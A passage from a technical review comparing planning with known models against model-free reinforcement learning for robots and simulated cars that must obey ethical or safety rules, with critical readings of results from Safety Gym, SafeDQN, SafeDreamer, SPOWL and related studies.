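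Georgiev and colleagues also tried two much simpler maps. When 90% of moves worked, a learner that moved at random and had a fixed learning rate of 0.1 found all the optimal values on both. At 70% this no longer worked, and the learning rate had to shrink as 1/n^0.7, where n is the number of times the robot had tried that action in that square. This schedule satisfies both conditions of the theorem. At 50% the learner succeeded on one map, but no exponent worked on the other. Exploring that second map and running Dijkstra's algorithm takes only 119 actions when moves are reliable. The theorem still holds there, but convergence can evidently take too long to be practical.

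The learner can behave well even when its values are wrong. With a rate of 0.5 and half its moves random, it got the starting value right in only 32% of runs on map 1 at 99%, but its trips still took 28 to 31 steps, as short as the planner's. Reaching the goal depends on how the actions are ranked, but a hospital that used the learned values to estimate intrusions per trip would need the values to be accurate.

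### Two Iowa studies of robots with unreliable sensors

In all these experiments the robot knows which square it is on. Two studies from the University of Iowa drop that assumption and give the robot tasks written in LTL. In *Model-based motion planning in POMDPs with temporal logic specifications*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2023) gave their programs the transition probabilities and the probability of each sensor reading. In *Model-free reinforcement learning for motion planning of autonomous agents with complex tasks*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave their programs neither set of probabilities.

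The planning and learning experiments both used two maps. The first is a grid of 10 by 10 squares, where 90% of moves go as intended and the robot's sensors report the right square 90% of the time. The robot must repeatedly visit area a and then area b, and some squares are traps it can never leave. The second is a virtual office of 16 squares, where a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, must take documents from the printer room to one of two offices without ever entering the storage room.

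If the transition and sensor probabilities are known, the program can keep a belief about the robot's position and automaton state. The 2023 study used a planner called SARSOP, which reduces computation by considering only beliefs the robot is likely to reach under good policies. It also trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values, on the same beliefs. Training took 8,000 simulated episodes and 49,450 seconds (nearly 14 hours), which Li and colleagues describe as more computationally intensive than SARSOP. Although the deep Q-network uses a form of Q-learning, its beliefs can't be updated without the transition and sensor probabilities, so it is another way to solve a known model.

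The 2024 study used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence of inputs in order. Its inputs were the last five sensor readings and the last three automaton states. The network trained for 15,000 episodes of 600 steps on the grid (9 million moves) and 10,000 episodes of 300 steps in the office (3 million moves). At one move per second, training in the 16-square office would take a real robot about 35 days.

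Both methods produced policies that completed the tasks in the sample runs. In the office, both had trouble when the robot could see in only one direction at a time, and the robot moved back and forth in the hallway where the squares look alike. Knowing the sensor probabilities isn't enough to determine which of two similar squares the robot is on.

The 2023 study also shows that planning with an exact model can fail when the reward is badly chosen. At first the robot earned a reward whenever its automaton was in an accepting state. SARSOP then found a policy that went to area a and stayed there, collecting rewards without ever visiting b. Li and colleagues fixed this by rewarding the robot only when the automaton changed state, and the 2024 study used the same reward for its repeated tasks.

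The tasks are similar enough to show that either approach can work, but the differences rule out a ranking:

| | Known probabilities (2023) | Recurrent network (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra information | Transition and sensor probabilities | Exact notice of the label of each square it reaches |
| Office, seeing four directions | 8 distinct readings | 13, because the directions come in a fixed order |
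| Office, seeing one direction | Wall, hallway, door or window | The same, plus a table, paintings and a flower |

The learner that was not given probabilities therefore had better sensors. Li and colleagues added the furniture and decorations to help training converge. The labels matter too, because a robot that is unsure of its position still receives an exact label when it enters the printer room. When the network received only these labels and not the automaton states, it failed to find an optimal policy in the office. The results are mostly sample paths and reward curves, without success rates, so they don't show which method completes its task more often.

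The recurrent network needs five readings before it can choose an action, so on the grid the trained robot begins with five random moves. This would be a problem in a hospital, because a robot that started beside the private ward could enter it during those moves.

### Grids without ethical rules

A small grid is useful for finding failures because the right answer is known for every square. If Q-learning with a fixed learning rate doesn't converge to the right values there, a hospital has little reason to trust the values it learns on a larger floor. Good results on a small grid are weaker evidence of how the method will perform on that floor. Georgiev and colleagues expect the same issues in higher dimensions, but they tested only two-dimensional grids where nobody else moves.

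None of the maps has a square that the robot may enter but shouldn't. The fastest method tries every action in every square, so in a hospital it would make at least 80 moves in a patient ward of 20 squares with four actions each. An engineer could prevent this with either method by marking the ward in advance. Without such a mark, Q-learning would probably intrude more because it makes many more moves, but the experiments measured only time, actions and values, not intrusions.

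The small-map comparisons also avoid the main weakness of each approach. Every planner had an exact model, either because the program supplied it or trying each action once revealed it. The best policy on these maps never has to choose actions at random, so Q-learning doesn't face the difficulty it has with an intrusion budget.

The Iowa office task is closer to ethically constrained navigation, since "never enter the storage room" has the same form as a rule about a private ward. But the recurrent network made 3 million moves while learning that rule, and a reward curve doesn't show whether a robot entered the storage room or got lost in the hallway.

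## Experiments with explicitly ethical rules

Researchers disagree about whether engineers should give a machine its ethical rules or let it learn them. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, argue for learning. They object that a rule-based program can't reason about conditions nobody has encoded or act sensibly while it is unsure what is right, and they expect fixed principles to fail in some new situations. Their alternative treats the correct values as a hidden fact about the world, much like a robot's location when its sensors are poor. The robot holds a belief about what people value, updates it when they answer questions or demonstrate a task, and picks the action with the best expected result under that belief.

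In one of their two examples, Burning Room, a person asks a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or about the robot. If there is a fire, the short route destroys the robot with probability 0.7. The long route is safe for the robot, but the object burns with probability 0.05. The robot can also ask the person first, at a cost of 0.5. Without discounting, Abel and colleagues get these values for a room on fire:

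| Robot's choice | Person prefers the robot | Person prefers the object |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | −11 | 6.5 |
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Ask, then take the better route | 5.2 | 6.0 |

They conclude that the robot should ask. But if both preferences are equally likely, asking averages 5.6, slightly less than the 5.7 for taking the long route without asking. The 5.7 also leaves out a penalty of 10 that their reward function sets for a destroyed object. Including it lowers the long route to 5.2 and asking to an average of 5.35, which makes asking the better choice.

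Abel and colleagues calculated these values from given probabilities and rewards. No robot learned by trial and error, so despite the paper's title this is planning with a known model. The paper offers the reassurance that such an agent wouldn't perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether doing so is wrong. The agent refrains because it can calculate beforehand how much an experiment would reduce its reward. A Q-learning robot that makes some of its moves at random doesn't make this calculation first, so it lacks that protection.

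Svegliato and colleagues argue for explicit rules. They accept that learning ethics from rewards and penalties has some appeal, since human ethical ideas also developed gradually, but they warn that the results "can lack stability or interpretability". Developers can also tell the public what an explicit rule covers. If a car's rules take account of pedestrians but not wildlife, developers can state this in the owner's manual. They could not do so for a car whose ethics consisted of several million network weights.

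The source of a rule is separate from the method a robot uses to find behaviour that obeys it. A planner can follow a rule inferred from recordings of good drivers, as in the virtue-ethics version of Svegliato's framework. A learner can also be trained on a rule that people have already stated. For example, *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) formalises the moral values first and then designs the learning environment. Almost all the experiments below start from a stated rule, so they mainly provide evidence about how to follow one.

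### Planned driving in a simulated city

Svegliato and colleagues tested their planner on a simulated car that crosses a city of streets, county roads and highways, with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour. On each road, the car meets heavy pedestrian traffic with probability 0.2 and light traffic otherwise. It then chooses to drive at the limit, 10 miles per hour below it or 10 above it. The reward measures time, so a price of morality of 20% means roughly that the ethical car needs a fifth more time than one without ethics. On three trips, the prices were:

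| Rule | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the limit | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Also stay below the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Weighted duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Weighted duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Weighted duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Imitate cautious drivers | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
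| Imitate cautious drivers who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

Much of this loss comes from obeying the speed limit. Without ethical rules, the car drives 10 miles per hour over the limit everywhere, and preventing this accounts for about 70% of the loss in the second row. Slowing down for pedestrians adds only 7 or 8 percentage points, partly because heavy traffic is rare in this city.

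The second rule and imitating cautious drivers produced identical figures, which suggests that the choice of moral theory made no difference there. The exemplars drive at the speed limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic, which is also the fastest behaviour the second rule permits. What the rule covers matters far more, since the second trip takes nearly twice as long once the exemplars avoid highways, the school and the college.

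That last row is odd, though, because the framework's definition permits any action that at least one exemplar took, so adding exemplars can't narrow the choice or raise the price. The simulated car must have had to match drivers who both were cautious and kept away from those places, a stricter rule than the formula gives.

The car drove in the same model the program had planned with, so these trips couldn't reveal violations caused by a wrong model. They measure how much worse the car does at its task when it follows the ethical rules and the model is correct.

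### Stating a rule and tuning a reward

Svegliato and colleagues also ran a study with seven planning and robotics experts, who knew MDPs but had no experience in ethics. Each expert received the finished model of the city and had to make the car obey a rule on its way to the office. The rule allowed the car to speed in light traffic or drive at the limit in heavy traffic at most once per trip on average, and never to speed in heavy traffic. The experts did this once by editing the reward function and once by filling in the duties, penalties and tolerance of the ethical framework, in random order.

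Every policy from the framework was optimal and had exactly one violation per trip. With most of the policies from edited rewards, the car either went faster and broke the rule too often or went slower than it needed to. The experts took 24 minutes on average to state the constraint and 45 to edit the rewards.

In both conditions, a planner computed the policy from the same known model. The study therefore compares constraints with rewards and doesn't test whether planning beats learning. The rule also suited the framework, which accepts a tolerance such as "at most once on average" as an input, whereas someone editing rewards has to search for penalties that produce it. A flat ban might have shown a smaller difference. With seven participants, the 21-minute figure is rough, but the pattern of failures is what one would expect from the mathematics of penalties.

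The designers of a model-free learner must express its rule through the reward, which is the harder of those two tasks. In *ME*, Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which experts needed four attempts on average to write a working reward for a 4-by-4 grid. They also cite a survey of autonomous-vehicle papers whose collision penalties range from 10 to 1,000.

Rigley and colleagues used Q-learning in their experiments and varied how its reward was written. A drone had to drop aid in a disaster area, cross a game reserve without scaring the animals, or bring a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest. For each task, they built five 20-by-20 grids and trained the drone on each grid with five successive hand-tuned rewards and one reward taken from a mathematical model that specialists in the field use. This made 90 experiments of up to 35,000 trials each. The mathematical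 model supplies the reward but not the transition probabilities, so the learning is still model-free. They found the modelled rewards more consistent and more effective than the hand-tuned ones.

In the defibrillator task, the two drones learned with different discount factors, 0.6 for the one with hand-tuned rewards and 0.9 for the one with the modelled reward. A reward 20 steps away keeps 12% of its value at 0.9 and about 0.004% at 0.6, so the hand-tuned drone could hardly take a distant patient into account. Using a model also doesn't remove the moral judgement. In the disaster task, the reward multiplies forecasts of lives lost, people affected and financial damage, and somebody had to decide that these three count equally.

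### Penalties that follow a ranking of norms

A restraining bolt, named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, attaches a rule to a learner from outside. In the original version, by De Giacomo and co-workers, the learner earns a bonus whenever it satisfies a formula in a variant of LTL. Agata Ciabattoni and Emery Neufeld explain the problems with this version, and how they and Radu Florin Tulcan changed it, in AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025). Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) keeps separate scores for separate aims.

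Conditional rules are hard to enforce with a bonus for compliance. Suppose the hospital's delivery robot must wait if a patient is standing in a doorway. Logically, the robot also satisfies this rule whenever the doorway is empty, so it collects the bonus then too. If each step carries a penalty of 1 and the bonus is 2, the robot gains 1 for every step it delays and never delivers the medicines. If the bonus is 0.5, the robot loses 2 overall by waiting four steps but only the 0.5 bonus by driving on, so it drives on. A bonus between 0.8 and 1 avoids both problems in this example. Neufeld and co-workers showed that in some scenarios no bonus works, and the agent either ignores the norm or procrastinates.

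They therefore replaced the bonus for compliance with a penalty for each violation. This also handles duties that arise only after another duty has been broken. For example, a driver should keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind, and if the car behind comes too close, the driver should slow down to leave more space ahead. Each duty gets its own penalty. But designers still had to find the penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent whenever a norm changed.

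The 2025 version, ordered normative restraining bolts, treats each norm as a separate objective, and the designer ranks them. An algorithm then calculates how large each penalty must be. An agent that learns the optimal behaviour is guaranteed to violate the norms as little as possible, with the highest-ranked norm taking priority. Designers can also switch individual norms off and on again.

This guarantee is similar to the theorem on ethical weights by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar. Both apply only once the agent behaves optimally, so they don't limit what it does while it is still learning.

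Neufeld and co-workers tested the method in a grid world where an agent gathers and delivers resources. In the example shown on AIhub, the agent has to reach a market by a deadline and should also stay out of dangerous areas, with the deadline ranked higher. The agent can't leave its starting place without crossing a dangerous area, so it commits one violation, the fewest possible. Later it could collect more resources by crossing another dangerous area, but it takes the permitted path. A planner with the same map and ranking could also find that path, and would not have to enter the dangerous areas during training.

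The University of Iowa group that trained a recurrent network in a 16-square office has also studied ethical rules. *Model-Free Motion Planning of Complex Tasks Subject to Ethical Constraints* (Xiao, Li and Wang, 2024) addresses planning under such rules without a transition model. A later article in *AI and Ethics*, *Reinforcement learning-based motion planning in partially observable environments under ethical constraints*, covers robots that can't fully observe their surroundings. An ethical rule that depends on past events would require the group's learner to distinguish more situations than the ban on the storage room did, because the same place can be permitted at one time and forbidden at another.

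### A car that learns to spread risk

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a simulated car on recorded traffic from six American cities. Their rule concerns how much risk the car imposes and on whom. For each pair of road users, the program calculates risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. Harm rises with the change in speed a person would suffer, which depends on mass. If a car of 1,500 kg hits a cyclist of 90 kg, bicycle included, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6.

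The ethical cost is a weighted sum of three terms. The first is the average risk to everyone involved. The second is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, which makes the cost higher when one person bears most of the danger. The third is the worst possible harm to anyone, however unlikely.

The second term can favour actions that make one party worse off and help no one. Suppose the risk is 0.02 for the car and 0.10 for a cyclist. The average is 0.06 and the difference is 0.08, so with equal weights the cost is 0.14. If the car takes a pointless risk that raises its own figure to 0.10, the average rises to 0.10 and the difference drops to zero. The cost falls to 0.10, although the cyclist is no safer and the passenger is worse off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. The first term prevents this effect only if its weight is large enough.

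The learner uses the Lagrangian method to keep the expected total cost below a limit. It also has a memory for recent observations, and it replays rare dangerous moments more often than ordinary ones, because the cost is close to zero most of the time. Each version trained for 1.5 million steps on 1,300 traffic scenes. At the simulator's 0.1 seconds per step, that is about 42 hours of driving. Li and Okhrin then tested the cars on 75 scenes they had held back. With the strictest of three cost limits, the average risks were:

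| Version of the car | Risk to others | Risk to the car itself |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Ethical cost as a fixed penalty | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Ethical cost limit, without memory | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| Ethical cost limit, without extra replay | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Complete method, limit on own risk only | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Complete method, ethical cost limit | 0.071 | 0.029 |

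The complete method reduced the risk to others by 82%, compared with 60% for a fixed penalty. When either the memory or the extra replay was missing, the cost limit did no better than the penalty. So although a constraint had a clear advantage over a penalty in the planning study with seven experts, here that advantage depends on whether the learner can learn the constraint. During training with the loosest limit, only the complete method ended up reliably within it.

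A selfish car, which limits only the risk to itself, still made others 75% safer than the car with no ethical cost did, so most of the benefit seems to come from driving carefully for any reason. Li and Okhrin report that the ethical car was also safer itself than the selfish car. This is true at the two stricter limits, but at the loosest one the selfish car's own risk was 0.025 and the ethical car's was 0.031. The results also vary widely from case to case, and the ethical car's 0.071 has a standard deviation of 0.074.

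Li and Okhrin looked for cases in which a collision was less than two seconds away and the risk to others was above 0.25. The ethical car still had three isolated cases, the fewest of any version. In one test scene, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with a traffic jam in the other lane. The complete version stays behind the cyclist, while the version without an ethical cost and the two versions with a part missing squeeze past.

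The learner has no transition model, but the training program uses something like one to compute the cost. It predicts where other vehicles will go with a separate neural network. For pedestrians and cyclists, it adds some noise to the paths they actually followed in the recording. The car isn't given these predictions, but it learns to avoid actions that are penalised because of them. If the prediction network misjudges how drivers behave at a junction, the car will learn the wrong level of caution there, just as a planner using the same predictions would compute the wrong level.

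The comparison also includes only learned drivers and no planner. Li and Okhrin took the harm formula and the general form of their risk cost from an earlier ethical trajectory planner, which scores candidate paths by similar measures. They credit such methods with verifiable safety guarantees but criticise them for needing careful tuning. Running that planner on the same 75 scenes would have tested the criticism.

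### A hospital robot and three classical methods

*Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department* (Taylor, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2021) compares a learner with planners for a hospital robot. It presents SafeDQN, a deep Q-network for a robot that delivers supplies. The robot should keep away from patients in critical condition, because interrupting their treatment could do serious harm.

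SafeDQN judges how ill a patient is from video. It relies on the observation that critically ill patients tend to have more staff around them and that the staff move faster. The acuity score is

score = average speed of movement × number of people / (1 + number of patients in the department)

Strangely, the division makes the same patient seem less ill on a busy day. A team of six around a patient scores 0.55 times its speed when the department has 10 patients, but only 0.29 times its speed when the department has 20. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that each department would have to adjust the threshold for a critical case.

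The reward includes the rule as a penalty that depends on the square: 0.04 for an ordinary square, 0.15 for one with a less urgent patient, 0.30 for one with a critical patient and 0.75 for a patient room. Passing a critical patient adds 0.26 to the ordinary penalty, the equivalent of six and a half ordinary steps, so the robot will take a detour of up to six extra steps to avoid disturbing the treatment of a heart attack.

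The robot trained for up to 10,000 episodes on simple grid maps, with five critical and five less urgent patients in random places. Taylor and colleagues then compared it over 100 runs with a random walk, with Dijkstra's algorithm and with A*, a relative of Dijkstra's algorithm that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to search faster. They did this on four maps and with two ways of measuring movement in the videos. Averaged over these eight conditions, the results were:

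| Method | Path length | Critical patients disturbed | Less urgent patients disturbed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 231.5 | 6.2 | 11.8 | −51.5 |
| A* | 11.5 | 0.19 | 0.39 | −2.3 |
| Dijkstra | 11.4 | 0.28 | 0.24 | −2.4 |
| SafeDQN | 11.4 | 0.06 | 0.75 | −0.7 |

SafeDQN disturbed far fewer critical patients than either planner, and the difference was statistically significant. About two thirds of the planners' disturbances came from a single condition, the fourth map with one of the two movement measures. But SafeDQN disturbed two to three times as many less urgent patients as the planners did. Under SafeDQN's reward function, the penalties for disturbing patients came to about 0.13 per run for SafeDQN, 0.11 for A* and 0.12 for Dijkstra. SafeDQN's much better reward must therefore come from something else, perhaps from keeping out of patient rooms.

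The planners didn't have the same information as the system they were compared with. Taylor and colleagues describe A* and Dijkstra's algorithm as methods that look for the shortest path, and they write that only their own system takes into account how ill the patients are. The planners disturbed critical patients because they weren't programmed to avoid them.

An engineer could easily have given Dijkstra's algorithm the rule, because it works with any weights that aren't negative, so the penalties of 0.04, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.75 can replace distances. If one route has ten squares, one of them next to a critical patient, and a clear route has 14, the penalties total 9 × 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.66 for the short route and 14 × 0.04 = 0.56 for the clear one. The algorithm would therefore choose the longer route. On a grid where every move works and the patients stay where they are, it finds the best possible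 path under those penalties, so SafeDQN could at most equal it.

Taylor and colleagues chose a model-free method because a real emergency department changes constantly and is hard to model. The reason is fair, but their simulated patients stay in one place, so the experiment leaves out the difficulty that was supposed to favour learning. SafeDQN's contribution is its estimate of acuity from video, which a planner could also use.

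The path lengths raise a further doubt, because SafeDQN's average path was shorter than Dijkstra's in seven of the eight conditions. This can't happen between the same two points on the same map, since Dijkstra's algorithm always finds a shortest path. Either the methods had different starting points and goals, or they could enter different squares. In the eighth condition, SafeDQN's paths averaged 17.2 steps, compared with 12.0 for Dijkstra and 11.2 for A*, and SafeDQN disturbed slightly more critical patients than A* did. Yet *Helping robots find their way in crowded emergency rooms* (2021), a news text from the university published by Healthcare in Europe, credits SafeDQN with the most efficient and safest paths "in all cases".

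### The same rule under different methods

An experiment testing whether planning or model-free learning follows an ethical rule better has to give both the same rule and the same information about the people it protects. SafeDQN's evaluation compares a learner with planners, but only the learner had the rule. The study with seven experts keeps the rule fixed and varies how people express it, using a planner in both conditions. Li and Okhrin compare four learning algorithms under the same ethical cost, and the Craftax experiments of Singh and co-workers also compare learners with one another.

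Other work instead considers more than one ethical theory. *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning* (Jones and Wray, 2024) examines how an agent's planning changes when the same ethical constraint is framed as a duty or in terms of utility. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) covers planning under several moral theories at once. Its test case, whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it, involves no navigation.

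The missing comparison would be easy to run because SafeDQN's maps are small, its penalties are published, and Dijkstra's algorithm would need a fraction of a second per map. A more informative version would have patients move and staff come and go, and would give the planner only a model estimated from the learner's training episodes. It would also have to count the patients each method disturbs while gathering that experience.

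## Simulated robots with continuous motion and safety limits

A robot on a grid is either in a forbidden square or outside it, and each move takes it to one of a few neighbouring squares. A robot with wheels and momentum can also brake too late or clip something while turning. Researchers usually test learning methods for such robots in physics simulators, where the standard task is to steer to a series of goals without touching hazards.

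This kind of test became standard with OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for measuring progress towards robots that respect safety limits even while learning. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei give the robot a reward for the task and a separate cost for touching hazards. The simulator rearranges everything at the start of each episode, so the robot can't succeed by memorising one route. The paper recommends reporting the final policy's reward, its cost, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training and so includes every mistake the robot makes while exploring.

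Ray and colleagues keep reward and cost separate because, as with the hospital's penalty of 40, nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. One objection is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake in it also makes the robot unsafe. They reply that prohibitions should at least be easier to reuse than rewards, since "do not hit people" applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another.

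*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the tests. In the PointGoal1 task, a small robot that can turn and drive must reach a goal, which then moves elsewhere. Some areas of the floor are hazards. Harder tasks add fragile vases or moving obstacles, and other robots have wheels or legs that are more difficult to control.

Ji and colleagues tested eight model-free algorithms with a cost limit of 25 per episode. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so if each step in a hazard adds a cost of 1, the limit lets the robot spend up to 2.5% of its time in hazards. On PointGoal1, four of the eight algorithms exceeded the limit, by 5% to 50%. On CarButton1, where a wheeled robot has to press buttons, all eight earned less than a tenth of the reward of an unconstrained learner, and six still exceeded the limit. For algorithms that use the Lagrangian method, the cost also oscillated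 around the limit during training, as the theory predicts.

### Planning inside a learned model

A world model is a transition model that a neural network learns from experience. It usually compresses the robot's sensor readings into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how that state will change, along with the reward and cost. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes how a robot can plan with a world model.

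The program compresses the current sensor readings and generates many sequences of actions, some at random and some from a learned policy. It runs each sequence through the world model and adds up the predicted reward and cost. It selects the sequences with the highest reward among those within the cost limit. If too few are within the limit, it selects those with the lowest cost instead. It then generates new sequences similar to the selected ones and repeats the process several times. The robot executes only the first action of the resulting plan, then takes new sensor readings and plans again.

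Engineers call this model predictive control. Replanning at every step keeps prediction errors from accumulating, because a real observation replaces the predicted one. It also requires a lot of computation while the robot is moving.

The cost limit applies to a whole episode, but the plan covers only a few steps. SafeDreamer therefore scales the predicted cost up:

estimated episode cost = (predicted cost over H steps / H) · L

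where H is the length of the plan and L the length of the episode. If H is 15 and L is 1,000, a single predicted contact counts as about 67, far above a limit of 25. Without discounting, one contact disqualifies any plan of up to 40 steps. A budget that would tolerate 25 contacts thus becomes, inside the planner, close to a ban on every contact the model foresees.

A planner that checks only the steps in its plan can't rule out contacts that happen after the plan ends. Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that used the simulator itself as its model, so its predictions were exact. It still had trouble staying safe among moving obstacles. They attribute this to its short horizon and to the lack of any estimate of safety violations beyond that horizon. One version of SafeDreamer adds such an estimate, learned from experience.

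In five tasks with camera images, SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3% less safety cost after 2 million steps. This version of SafeDreamer trains a policy on trips simulated by its learned model, then follows that policy without planning while the robot moves. The result is therefore evidence for learning a model, but not for planning each action with one. Planning each action earned more reward around moving obstacles. The trained policy was better at pushing a box because the planner's short random sequences rarely included the best technique, which is to wedge the robot's head into a gap.

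Huang and colleagues point out that the robot starts each episode in a safe place and could avoid all cost by never moving. A cost near zero is therefore impressive only if the robot also earns a good reward.

### Five million steps with and without a model

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) states that methods with a learned model typically need fewer samples than model-free methods, and it lists no intrinsic safety guarantee for model-free methods. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) presents SPOWL, which combines a learned policy with a planner that looks only three steps ahead.

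SPOWL compares each plan with its own cautious policy instead of using a fixed cost limit. With a low fixed limit, the robot hardly explored and learned little, and with a higher one its violations rose steeply. SPOWL keeps a plan only if the model predicts at least as much reward as the policy's average and no more cost. The robot takes the plan's first action if that action also looks at least as good as the policy's in both reward and cost. Otherwise, it follows the policy. The planner supplied more than 60% of the actions.

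Latyshev and colleagues trained each method for 5 million steps, or about 5,000 full episodes. For PointGoal1, the last column below multiplies their cost rates by the number of steps:

| Method | World model? | Final reward | Final cost per episode | Total cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL | Yes | 26.9 | 1.5 | 66,500 |
| SafeDreamer | Yes | 12.0 | 10.3 | 80,000 |
| TD-MPC2, no safety limit | Yes | 27.5 | 52.3 | 257,500 |
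| CPO, limit 25 | No | 19.2 | 31.0 | 137,500 |
| CVPO, limit 25 | No | 15.3 | 22.9 | 148,000 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, limit 25 | No | 14.5 | 19.7 | 180,500 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, limit 2 | No | 8.5 | 13.5 | 111,000 |

The two safe world-model methods had the lowest costs during and after training. TD-MPC2, on which SPOWL's world model is based, had the highest, so a world model doesn't make a robot safe unless the method also uses it to limit cost.

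The final costs somewhat exaggerate SPOWL's advantage. Three of the model-free settings had a cost limit of 25 and ended up near it, as intended, while SPOWL's target was close to zero. But PPO-Lagrangian was still not competitive when its limit was lowered to 2. It far exceeded that limit and lost much of its reward.

Even SPOWL accumulated 66,500 units of cost during training, as much as the finished policy would incur in about 44,000 episodes. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations may occur early in training and say they next aim to reduce them.

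The loss of reward also depends on how crowded the floor is. SPOWL earned about 2% less reward than TD-MPC2 on PointGoal1 and 50% less on PointGoal2, which has more hazards and adds vases. SafeDreamer was safer than SPOWL on PointGoal2, with zero final cost and about a fifth less cost during training. However, it earned less than half as much reward as SPOWL.

With the four-legged robot Doggo, the model-free methods earned zero reward in every setting. Their final policies also had zero cost, except for PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 25, which had a cost of 21.8. CPO had the lowest training cost of any method. Latyshev and colleagues report a reward of 1.1 for SafeDreamer, yet they write that model-free algorithms learn successfully in this task while SafeDreamer stagnates.

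### Scores that don't carry over

SafeDreamer did much worse in these experiments than in Huang and colleagues' own, where it reached nearly zero cost on PointGoal1 with camera images as well as with simpler sensor readings. Latyshev and colleagues used only the simpler readings. Software differences may also contribute to the gap. When Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of CPO on PointGoal1, the final cost was 1.10 times the limit in one and about twice the limit in the other two.

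*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), which presents a model-free method, follows two earlier papers in making each simulated time step 2.5 times as long to speed up learning. The robot can then travel further in 1,000 steps, so its reward and cost are not comparable with results from the original time step.

Running all the methods on the same courses avoids this problem. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation* (Xu et al., 2022) tested model-free, model-based and safe variants of reinforcement learning on a large shared set of navigation courses and in real environments. It examined how well the methods handle uncertainty, stay safe, learn from limited trial and error, and generalise to new places. A hospital robot would need to do all four. A learned model might save thousands of trials in one building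 and still predict badly in the next.

For planning with a known model, *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is the more useful test bed. It can give a method the robot's equations of motion and constraints, and it can repeat exactly the same disturbances for every method. This allows a fair comparison between traditional controllers and learners, which the Safety-Gymnasium comparisons above hardly provide.

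Known equations of motion can also help a model-free learner. *C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) uses them to calculate the volume of space a robot could reach without a collision in roughly the time it needs to stop. The ordinary navigation reward is then multiplied by the logarithm of that volume. A drone flying fast towards a wall has little safe space left, so it receives a smaller reward than a slow drone in the same place. In 100 simulated layouts, this raised the success rate from 82% to 99%, but the drone took 16% longer to clear the obstacle. Daubt and Redder didn't compare their method with other safe learners. Their reward suits a rule about slowing down near people because it depends on speed as well as distance.

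### A more accurate model with more collisions

In July 2026, *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested whether a planner with a better model has fewer accidents by keeping the planner the same and changing the model. A simulated robot crosses an arena 10 metres square with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. The robot measures distances in 32 directions but can't directly observe how the obstacles are moving.

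Wang trained four kinds of world model on the same 200 recorded episodes. The planner then tried 50 sequences of ten actions at each step. Over 200 test episodes per model, the results were:

| World model | Prediction error | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with a latent state | 0.720 | 12% | 77.5% |
| Average of three models | 0.898 | 38% | 52% |
| Physics formula with a learned correction | 1.176 | 18% | 71.5% |
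| Network without a physics formula | 1.470 | 14% | 76% |

The most accurate model also had the fewest collisions, but the second most accurate, an average of three models, had by far the most. The collision rates are uncertain by 4 to 7 percentage points, so 12%, 14% and 18% are too close to rank, while 38% is clearly worse. The average's result is especially odd because all three of its models are the type shown in the third row. Averaging them reduced the prediction error by about a quarter but doubled the collisions.

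More data also did little to reduce collisions. When Wang increased the training set for the last model from 25 to 400 episodes, the model's error fell from 3.42 to 1.01, but its collision rate fell only from 16% to 14%.

Accuracy may matter so little here because the planner apparently scored each sequence almost entirely by how close it ended to the goal, with no penalty for passing near an obstacle. A planner that gives no weight to collisions can't benefit much from predicting them. The experiment therefore shows that prediction error is a poor way to choose a model for this planner, but it doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant when a planner has to obey a rule.

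Wang's other experiment did add a charge for risk. One version charged for the model's uncertainty, measured by how much several predictions of the same plan disagreed. Many methods that learn from recorded data use this as a warning sign, on the theory that a robot should avoid situations its model doesn't understand. The other versions charged for closeness to obstacles, for a short time until collision, or for danger as estimated by a small network trained on past collisions. The collision rates were:

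| Charge | None | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
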